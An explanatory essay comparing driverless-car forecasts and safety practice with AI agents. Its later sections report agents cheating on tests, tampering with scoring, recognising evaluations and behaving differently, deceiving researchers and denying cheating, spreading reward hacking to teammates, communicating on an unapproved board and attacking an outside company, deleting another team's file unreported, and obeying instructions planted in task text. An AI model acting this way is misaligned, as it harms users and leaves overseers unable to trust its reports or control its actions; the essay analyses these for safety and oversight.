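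Brooks has also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he thought the company was years from any realistic deployment of a car without a steering wheel, but the Cybercab began carrying passengers eight months later. In mid-2026, he declared in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that his 50-city forecast was safe 18 months early, because for it to fail, Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15 cities and would still need to more than triple that number, so he will probably be right about this forecast.

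### Four claims that people confused

"Self-driving cars are coming" can mean that a car can complete a demonstration, that a company can run a service in one city, that the service makes money, or that a car can drive anywhere. Google announced a fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public five years later, in one group of Phoenix suburbs. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo was still losing money in late 2026, and Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not yet exist.

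Most of the failed forecasts were about things harder than what driverless cars had been shown to do. Urmson's son could skip learning to drive only if a car could take him almost anywhere a teenager might want to go. Zimmer and Ford predicted large commercial fleets. But the evidence in 2015 and 2016 came mostly from demonstrations and supervised tests.

Brooks has pointed out that the meaning of "self-driving" also changed. People once meant a family car that needed no driver, and now they usually mean a taxi service. By his count, 18 of the 20 executive forecasts he collected in 2017 had passed their deadlines by January 2026, and none had come true. That result depends partly on his strict definition, since a passenger in San Francisco can take a ride that looks much like what some of those executives described.

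### Why the dates were wrong

A demonstration provides very little evidence about how often a car fails. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, a flawless 10-mile drive shows with 95% confidence only that the car makes a serious mistake less than once every 3.3 miles. The company can also choose the route and the weather, and try again if something goes wrong. The car in Tesla's 2016 video crashed during the project, according to Rinehart.

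Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In a podcast interview in October 2025, he blamed the long wait that followed on the "march of nines." A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy said each nine takes about the same amount of work, and his team at Tesla had gained perhaps two or three in five years. A passenger would easily notice the improvement from 90% to 99%, but could take hundreds of trips without noticing the one from 99.9% to 99.99%.

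Urmson's calculation implies that driving needs eight nines. American drivers make a mistake that causes a crash about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions a mile, so to match them it can make only one such mistake in 100 million decisions. At Karpathy's pace, going from one nine to eight would take 12 to 18 years. This estimate is very rough, because Karpathy did not specify what his percentages measured, but it is consistent with Waymo's history. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone 15 years later. Urmson presented his calculation a few minutes before he mentioned his son's license, so he knew the problem was difficult but underestimated how long it would take to solve.

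*Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) set a higher standard, based on traffic deaths. At one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile, people make one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. Vance compared this with text-generating models that a safety research group had made unusually reliable, which still failed about once in 33,000 attempts. Vance mainly argued that machine-learning tests reward good average performance, while driving also requires good worst-case performance.

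Readers reasonably objected that few driving decisions are a matter of life and death, because a driver who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back. The same applies to software. An automated driving system that misreads one camera image gets another a fraction of a second later. Counting decisions therefore exaggerates how far machines had to improve, although people do crash very rarely for the amount they drive. Vance's and Urmson's estimates differ by a factor of 100 because they count different mistakes and different decisions.

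Even a car that drives well needs maps, permits and a business around it, and these take time. One of Waymo's less obvious costs, according to Brooks, is paying gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Other staff clean the cars and plug them in. A taxi driver does all this as part of the job. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, but it had fewer than 4,500 driverless cars in November 2026.

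Zimmer had expected to move through the stages much faster. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) describes his plan for fixed routes as early as 2017, flexible routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018, and full autonomy after that. Starting with easier conditions was sensible, and Waymo did much the same, but Waymo took three years on its first city alone.

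### What the speakers stood to gain

An early target date helps a company raise money, hire engineers and attract partners. Ford announced its 2021 target together with investments in four technology companies and a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. In a presentation, Lyft promised a billion self-driving rides a year by 2025. It also said that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities, and invited developers of self-driving cars to join its platform. Tesla's share price has depended heavily on hopes for driverless cars. In 2025, RBC Capital attributed 59% of its price target for the company to robotaxis.

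Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Brooks founded a company that makes warehouse robots, and he compares them favorably with Waymo's cars because his robots have no remote operators.

Incentives are only part of the explanation. Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in self-driving vehicles by late 2022, which suggests that at least some people believed the forecasts. Outsiders with less to gain were also wrong. A World Economic Forum report predicted that driverless vehicles would produce $3.1 trillion in benefits to society by 2021.

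### Recent AI forecasts were too slow

If forecasts about AI followed the same pattern, progress should have fallen behind them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and mostly found the opposite:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
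| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

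Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so this result supports his side of the debate. But he counts his own misses, and the gaps are too large to be explained by a favorable choice of forecasts. The more serious limitation is that most of the forecasts concerned test scores and revenue. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

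Arithmetic can explain why people were too optimistic about cars and too pessimistic about AI test scores. Suppose each round of work multiplies the odds of success by ten. A system that starts with a 1% success rate then rises to about 9%, 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. Somebody who sees it at 9% will probably expect too little from the next round, and somebody who sees it at 91% will probably expect too much. Todd admits he made the first mistake by not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Car executives made the second when they saw cars that already drove well most of the time.

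Rinehart's shortcut is unreliable because Musk's forecast about AI was much closer than his forecasts about robotaxis. In 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than the smartest human" within two years, according to Quartz. AI does not yet surpass the smartest people at everything, but Todd thinks it arguably already does at solving mathematical problems.

### Where AI could still be late

Karpathy applied the lesson of the nines to AI agents in the same October 2025 interview. He said they "just don't work" and would need about a decade, because they could not learn continually or use a computer well enough (Coacci, 2025, *As workers fear for AI job cuts*). His estimate already looks too pessimistic for much software work. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours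 by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

But 80% reliability is less than one nine (90%). At that rate, an agent working without anyone checking its work would complete five such tasks in a row only about 33% of the time. METR's measure tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete at a fixed level of reliability, while robotaxi companies had to make one task far more reliable. Rapid progress on task length does not guarantee that reliability will improve as quickly.

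Many uses of AI don't need to be as reliable as driving because the user can try again. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 99.2% of the time. This works only if the attempts fail independently and the user can recognize a good answer. Mathematicians can check a proof, and programmers can run tests, but driving into a closed freeway lane can't be undone. Karpathy makes a similar distinction within software, where a mistake in a casual project matters little but one in a widely used product could expose millions of people's personal data.

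AI software also spreads more easily than cars. A company can offer a new model to its existing customers at once, without buying vehicles or applying for road permits. By Brooks's account, Waymo's annualized revenue was only about $350 million at the start of 2026. Still, good software can spread slowly, because customers have to change how they work and many prefer to see others try it first. Brooks notes that Microsoft did not accept Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, until 2012.

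### Which AI forecasts the driving record bears on

The driving record is most useful for judging forecasts that AI will do a whole job unsupervised where one mistake can cause serious, permanent harm, as in surgery. Vance estimated that about one in 300,000 cosmetic operations on healthy patients ends in death. If each operation gives a surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, an AI surgeon would have to make one in no more than one of every 60 million chances to match that rate. Hospitals and regulators would also want evidence, which would take time to collect even if the system were already good enough.

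The failed forecasts for driverless cars are much weaker evidence about when AI will reach a test score, prove a theorem or write a program that people can check before using it. Driverless cars were delayed largely by rare failures, physical operations and the need for permission to work in public, which do little to slow progress on these tasks. Todd's results are better evidence about when AI will achieve them.

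Forecasts about office work fall between the two. "AI will do accounting by 2028" could mean that an agent can prepare one tax return correctly, that a firm can sell the agent's work after an accountant checks it, that the firm can do so at a profit, or that the agent can handle any client alone. The first two may be possible years before the last. Google's car drove a passenger without a human driver nine years before everyone in San Francisco could order a driverless ride.

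## How open-ended AI agents differ from driverless cars

Robotaxis and AI agents both act without waiting for a person to approve each step. Several writers have therefore used the history of driverless cars to argue about AI in general, but they draw different lessons from it.

### Four readings of the driving record

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who was a senior safety adviser at NHTSA, makes the broadest claim. Her 2023 article, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, draws five lessons:

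- Automation moves human error from driving to programming.
- Nobody can easily predict how an AI system will fail.
- Estimating probabilities is different from using judgment when information is missing.
- A model needs upkeep, because the world changes after training.
- A machine can disrupt the system around it, as stopped robotaxis do when they block a street.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, offers the same five for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker." Her example of poor judgment is a Cruise robotaxi that started a left turn in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn, hit it. She argues that language models rely on the same kind of statistical prediction and will fail for the same reason.

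But systems that share a method can fail at different rates. Waymo's cars also rely on statistical guesses, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cummings thought language models were less dangerous than cars because they could only produce nonsense. An agent can now act on that nonsense by sending a payment or running a program, which makes her list more relevant to language models than it was in 2023.

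Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, wrote a 2025 book on "embodied" AI, meaning machines that use learned software to act in the physical world. Embedded Online Conference's *Embodied AI Safety* describes robotaxis as its concrete example. In a two-part podcast interview, Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he extends the lessons to anything with AI in it. He says traditional safety standards assume a defined use, a defined environment and a person who will call off a trip in bad weather. An autonomous machine has to enforce those limits itself, so Koopman (2025) asks who prevents misuse and what happens when the machine leaves the environment it was designed for.

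Those questions apply to agents, but Koopman's method for answering them may not. The method begins with a list of hazards. That list is manageable for a car because most of the harm a car can do comes from hitting something or getting in the way, but an agent's hazards depend on a task its developer has not seen.

In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) argues that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific." He opens with a 2016 survey that asked whether a driverless car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. Waymo's recalls support his point, since they concerned chains, floodwater and school buses, and none involved choosing whom to hit. However, engineers learned most of those specifics from failures on public roads. Learning this way is tolerable if the first failures are small, but not if an agent's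 first serious failure is a disaster.

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work at policy institutes that favor light regulation, see the same history as a warning against too many rules. In 2017, Congress considered two bills to create a federal framework for driverless cars but passed neither. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but they argue that excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard." They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models.

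The dates weaken this argument, because neither Uber in 2018 nor Waymo in 2020 had enough evidence to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. Arizona let companies operate with very few conditions, yet fleets there stayed small for years, so the main obstacle was probably the technology. The case for speed is much stronger now that Waymo has a long safety record. Even so, Scientific American argues that rigorous regulation would help the industry earn public trust.

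Frazier and Thierer's argument also depends on knowing how much harm delay causes. For cars, that harm can be measured in road deaths. Delaying an accounting agent mostly costs money, whereas delaying a medical one might lead to deaths, so regulators would have to weigh each use separately.

### Cars and agents side by side

| Feature | Robotaxi | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Steering, speed, signals and doors | Anything its software tools allow |
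| Limits on where it works | Roads, speeds and weather | Access to files and accounts is easy to limit, kinds of task much less so |
| Human benchmark | Crashes per mile | Missing for most office work |
| Harm | Usually visible within seconds | May stay hidden for months |
| Safe stop | Usually available, though it may block traffic | Easy to pause, but work may be half finished |
| Copies | Thousands of cars | Possibly millions of simultaneous sessions |
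| Hostile users | Need to be near the car or break into its systems | Can send text from anywhere |
| Ownership and updates | Often one company | Often split between several |

An agent's wide range of actions makes it much harder to test than a driverless car. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that an agent's ability to do tasks carries over to new ones more readily than its ability to do them safely, because the link between a task and how to do it safely can be more complex than the link between a task and how to do it at all. For example, an agent might use the same banking tool to pay suppliers and refund customers. But a safe refund also requires checking that the customer paid, and an agent trained only on supplier payments might skip that check.

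Delayed harm weakens the incentive to be careful. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that markets can reward safety when everyone can see who caused the harm, as with self-driving cars, but not when they can't, as with social media. Agents could resemble either case. A payment leaves a record of who sent it, but a subtle mistake in a market report may lead to a bad decision that nobody traces back to the agent.

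Divided ownership makes faults harder to correct. Waymo owns its cars and writes their software. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a third may give it access to customer records. Koopman proposes that whichever company can fix a driverless car's software should pay for the harm it does, but each of these companies can fix only part of an agent. The company that trained the model can replace a version it hosts itself overnight, though this may invalidate the tests its customers ran on the old one. It cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

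### Driving is an open world too

The difference between open-ended agents and driverless cars is easy to exaggerate, because a car has few controls but meets situations that can't all be listed in advance. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a truck. The truck driver backed up slowly, expecting the vehicle behind to back up too, and hit it. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse. Koopman recalls that some early systems failed to recognize people wearing yellow, because their training data did not include raincoats or construction vests.

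Driverless cars can also have hostile users. Cummings cites researchers who put four stickers on a stop sign and made a vision algorithm read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Attacks on agents are easier to scale, because an attacker has to alter each sign by hand but can email thousands of agents at once.

In some respects an agent is easier to contain than a car. A company can give an agent read-only access to one folder, and then even a badly confused agent can do little damage. No similar restriction is possible for a car on a street, because it can hurt people whenever it is moving.

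### An agent that manages a company's accounts

Suppose a company with 200 employees gives an agent its bookkeeping. The agent records invoices, pays suppliers, runs the payroll and prepares tax returns.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an agent that pays a company's invoices might cover two bank accounts, one currency, suppliers already on file and payments of up to $5,000. The company's bank could enforce most of those limits, which is safer than relying on the agent to follow an instruction. But an ODD also includes operating conditions, and the developer may have designed this agent to handle only genuine invoices. A driverless car can detect heavy rain and pull over, but a good forgery looks like an ordinary invoice, so the agent may leave its ODD without any sign that it has.

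For an AI agent that does a company's bookkeeping, the closest equivalent of a crash is a payment to the wrong person. A missed payroll, a false tax return or a leak of everyone's salaries would also count, so a definition based only on lost money would be too narrow. Some errors would take a long time to surface. If the agent put a monthly expense in the wrong tax category in January, it could make the same mistake 12 times before an auditor noticed. The company could count errors per 1,000 transactions, but it probably has no such figure for its human bookkeepers, so it could not tell whether the agent was an improvement.

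An agent's minimal risk condition might be to stop making new payments, save its work and tell a named person what it has and has not finished. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that, in high-stakes work, an agent should ask for clarification or abstain instead of making a confident error. An agent that can't read an invoice should therefore leave it unpaid and ask.

But stopping halfway can do harm, as can stopping a car in a traffic lane. If the agent stops on payday after paying 60 of the 200 employees, the other 140 go without their wages. If somebody restarts the job from the beginning, the first 60 are paid twice. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes treating agents as transactional systems, an idea from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or none do. The agent could prepare all 200 payments and release them as one batch. If a problem arose before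 the release, the safe response would be to cancel the batch. After the release, the safe response would be to record what happened and leave the payments alone, because the agent cannot simply undo them.

The company could also require a person to approve the release. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls this conditional automation, in which the agent does the work but hands back control for critical actions. This would work well for a monthly payroll, but a person approving hundreds of small supplier payments a day would soon click through them with little attention.

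### How small errors compound

Even a short bookkeeping job may take an agent 100 steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, that gives

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An agent that is right 99 times out of 100 would therefore finish only about 37% of these jobs without a mistake.

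Agents can complete long jobs much more reliably when they correct their own mistakes. When a program fails to run, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its rate would rise to 99.9%, and it would finish about 90% of 100-step jobs correctly. In bookkeeping, it can check its ledger against the bank statement. But an agent that pays a forged invoice gets no error message, and a check after the payment may be too late.

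Mistakes also tend to cluster. If an agent still got 1% of all steps wrong, but made all its mistakes in the hardest tenth of its jobs, it would finish 90% of jobs perfectly and average ten mistakes in each of the others.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how the simple formula can mislead. Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If every step had been equally hard and one failure had ended the attempt, that would imply a success rate of about 96% per step and an average of 18 completed steps. The model averaged 22. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but one would expect a higher average if the hardest steps came late.

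An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable an agent's failures are. Two agents may both complete 90% of their tasks, but one may always fail at the same tenth while the other fails at any task one time in ten. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it gets wrong, but it can't do this with the second because any task might fail. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

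### Agents that act differently during a test

The biggest difference is that an agent may act against its instructions or behave differently when it recognizes a test. Robotaxis break rules too, but they have one task and don't choose among thousands of ways to do it. An agent can look for a way around a restriction that stops it from finishing its work.

It may also follow the wrong instructions. The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that obeyed the text of its task over a direct instruction from its owner. OpenAI also reported that the model was worse at retaining instructions over long runs. With the accounts agent, a sentence in a supplier's invoice could override the company's own payment rules.

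UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models under test took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, but caused no real-world harm. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases.

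That result is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way outside a test, and many can tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. For a random pair with one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

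Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked whether they are being tested, but not how often models consider that question during their own work or whether they change their behavior as a result. Some evidence suggests this matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

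A safety test can overstate or understate how safe a model is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that a model may look safer partly because it recognizes the test. Li and colleagues add that it may also behave worse because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

This undermines the statistics that work for cars. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if an agent recognizes 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 600 measure its ordinary behavior. At the same confidence level, they show only that it fails less than once in 200 attempts. The testers would not know which 600 they were, and running more tests that the agent can recognize would not help.

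Volkswagen caused a similar problem when its engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI developer can also watch an agent in real use, but by then the agent may already have access to a company's bank account.

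## Driving-safety practices applied to AI agents

A company that doubts an agent's test results can still limit what the agent is able to do, release it gradually and prepare to withdraw it. Robotaxi operators do all three, but AI developers mostly learned these practices elsewhere. Only the first two rows of the table contain ideas that writers on AI took from driving.

| Practice | Version for AI agents | Origin |
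|---|---|---|
| Autonomy levels | Scales for how much an agent does alone | SAE driving levels, in some versions |
| Liability by level | Proposal to move responsibility from user to developer | British law on self-driving cars |
| Bounded domain | Limits on tools, data and spending | Computer security |
| Human fallback | Approval requests for risky actions | Business controls, such as a second signature |
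| Staged release | Access for selected users first | Software testing |
| Readiness decision | Safety cases and release thresholds | Older hazardous industries, such as nuclear power |
| Failure rate | Share of test runs in which an agent cheats | Software benchmarks |
| Incident reporting | Duties under California and EU law | Product safety and cybersecurity law |
| Rollback | Withdrawing or restricting a model | Software maintenance |

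### Limits on tools, data and spending

An operator can use a map to keep its robotaxis off freeways. The nearest equivalent for an agent is software that sits between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to open a file, run a program or send money, the software checks the request against fixed rules and can refuse it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several such controls, including permission gates, spending budgets and sandboxes, where an agent can run code without reaching other systems.

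Written instructions are a much weaker limit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

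A rule outside the model doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and found that one fixed rule, applied whenever they used a tool, cut successful cheats by about 79%. Dang works for a security vendor with an interest in this result, but the experiment was demanding because the models were trying to cheat.

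Unlike a robotaxi, an agent can combine permitted actions to get a forbidden result, so it may also find a way around a boundary that its developer thought was closed. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started tests with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. The agents noticed one another through an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

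### Autonomy levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE driving levels to AI systems. A system does a single automated task at Level 1, a range of tasks at Level 2, and everything without oversight at Level 5.

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user directs every action at Level 1, shares the work at Level 2, gives advice at Level 3, approves certain actions at Level 4 and only watches at Level 5. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a company can keep a very capable agent at a low level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses this scale to set how strictly a company should control each agent. It also traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely,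 which is older than the SAE levels of driving automation.

Defining autonomy levels by the user's role suits agents better than counting tasks. Few agents have an operational design domain as clear as a Level 4 car's. An agent may read invoices unsupervised but ask before paying them, so assigning a level to each kind of action makes more sense than assigning one to the whole agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several competing scales, so a level number means little unless the seller names the scale. There is little evidence so far that labeling agents this way makes them safer.

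Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) draws on Britain's laws on automated vehicles to propose who should pay when AI agents cause harm. Users would remain mostly liable for agents at the two lowest levels of autonomy, and developers would bear more liability as users have less control. Interface also proposes compulsory logs of agents' decisions and insurance under which insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

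The British model works partly because one authorized company is responsible for how each car drives. Several companies may share responsibility for an AI agent, a problem Interface recognizes. Its proposal also allows handoffs, in which a prompt returns control, and with it responsibility, to the user. A developer could then reduce its liability by constantly asking for approval, even if users had no time to read the requests.

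### Approval requests

Many agents ask a person for approval before a risky step, such as deleting files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. A better test would be to insert requests that a careful person should refuse and count how many people refuse them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

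People are likely to do badly on such a test. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reviews 200 a day, a dangerous one will appear about once a week. Uber's safety driver failed at this kind of task, watching for rare failures. Many agents could also ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

Reviewers often depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing, which may be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. However, no agent in any of METR's cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. A reviewer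 who checks the logs is therefore much better able to detect a false account than one who reads only the agent's request.

People would struggle to read all the logs of an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that conventional monitoring may not work for agents because of their speed and scale. Companies will probably have software check most actions and have people review only the few that could do serious, permanent harm.

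### Staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. This limited how many people could misuse the model and gave software makers time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Developers had released models in stages long before that, as when OpenAI published its text-generating model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

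Robotaxi companies expand by adding streets, while AI companies expand mostly by adding users, who choose their own tasks. A general release can therefore expose a model to thousands of new kinds of work in one day, even if the earlier stages were careful.

Selected users are also less likely to attack the model. Public contests help test models against such attacks. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran one with AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to misbehave, and 62,000 succeeded. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

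The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests, and one of the models involved was for internal use only. A staged release that begins with the first outside user would not have prevented it. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, partly covers this earlier stage. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

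### Safety cases and release decisions

In a safety case for an AI model, the developer usually argues that the model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument stops holding as models improve. Good behavior is hard to establish if the model can recognize a test. Much therefore depends on the safeguards, and the July attack showed that a leading developer could be wrong about how well its own safeguards work.

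SB 53 requires some of the material for a safety case but not the case itself. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they define dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the risks, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also summarize the results for each new frontier model. California's DMV must approve a driverless car, but nobody in the state government has to accept a developer's safety argument before it releases a model.

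Outside evaluators could provide part of that check, but *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for them will create meaningful oversight. Evaluators also lack an agreed measure of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists open questions about how to calculate the risks of advanced AI.

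On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the best public evidence that a release decision can stop a valuable product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. During internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

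OpenAI gave up a major launch, so its bar evidently constrains its releases to some extent. But one blocked release does not show how many faults the tests miss, and without knowing the bar, outsiders can't tell how narrowly this model failed or others passed. The delay was also short, since by mid-November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

### Why a cheating rate is not a crash rate

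Gray Swan runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheats, which includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish a job. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

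The tracker is useful for comparing models because every model faces the same scenarios, and a gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be chance. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating the same 25 scenarios makes each result more precise but doesn't show what the agent would do in a new one.

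Waymo's crash rate comes from real trips, so common situations count for more than rare ones. Gray Swan's researchers chose their scenarios, and nobody knows how often similar ones arise in real work. This matters because agents cheat much more in some situations than in others. In the July tests, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

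Suppose an agent cheats on 60% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of all others. It will cheat about 30% of the time in a test where half the tasks are impossible, but about 0.4% of the time in an office where one task in 200 is. Only the office figure resembles a rate per mile, and a company has to record what its agents do in ordinary work to calculate it.

Crashes are also much easier to detect than cheating. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reports that earlier audits found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Different models and counting methods may explain part of the gap, but so may the thoroughness of the search. NIST, the US standards agency behind the 0.3% figure, warns that its numbers reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about how any model behaves.

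Agents can pick up cheating from one another, too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Among agents who knew that work passing the visible tests would count but saw no teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat helped only partly, as 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

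The cheating rate for agents working alone could badly understate the rate for the same agents working as a team, because teammates may copy one another's cheating. Robotaxis can share a fault, but one Waymo entering a closed lane does not lead others to do the same.

Collections of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they lack a measure of total use comparable to a robotaxi's mileage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody can say whether that is a lot without knowing how many jobs agents did over the same period. AI companies could publish the number of jobs by type, as Waymo publishes its miles.

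### What companies have to report

The table compares the federal crash-reporting order for robotaxis with the main AI laws.

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | Crashes above set levels of harm, if the system was on in the previous 30 seconds | NHTSA | Five days, or the 15th of the next month for minor crashes |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
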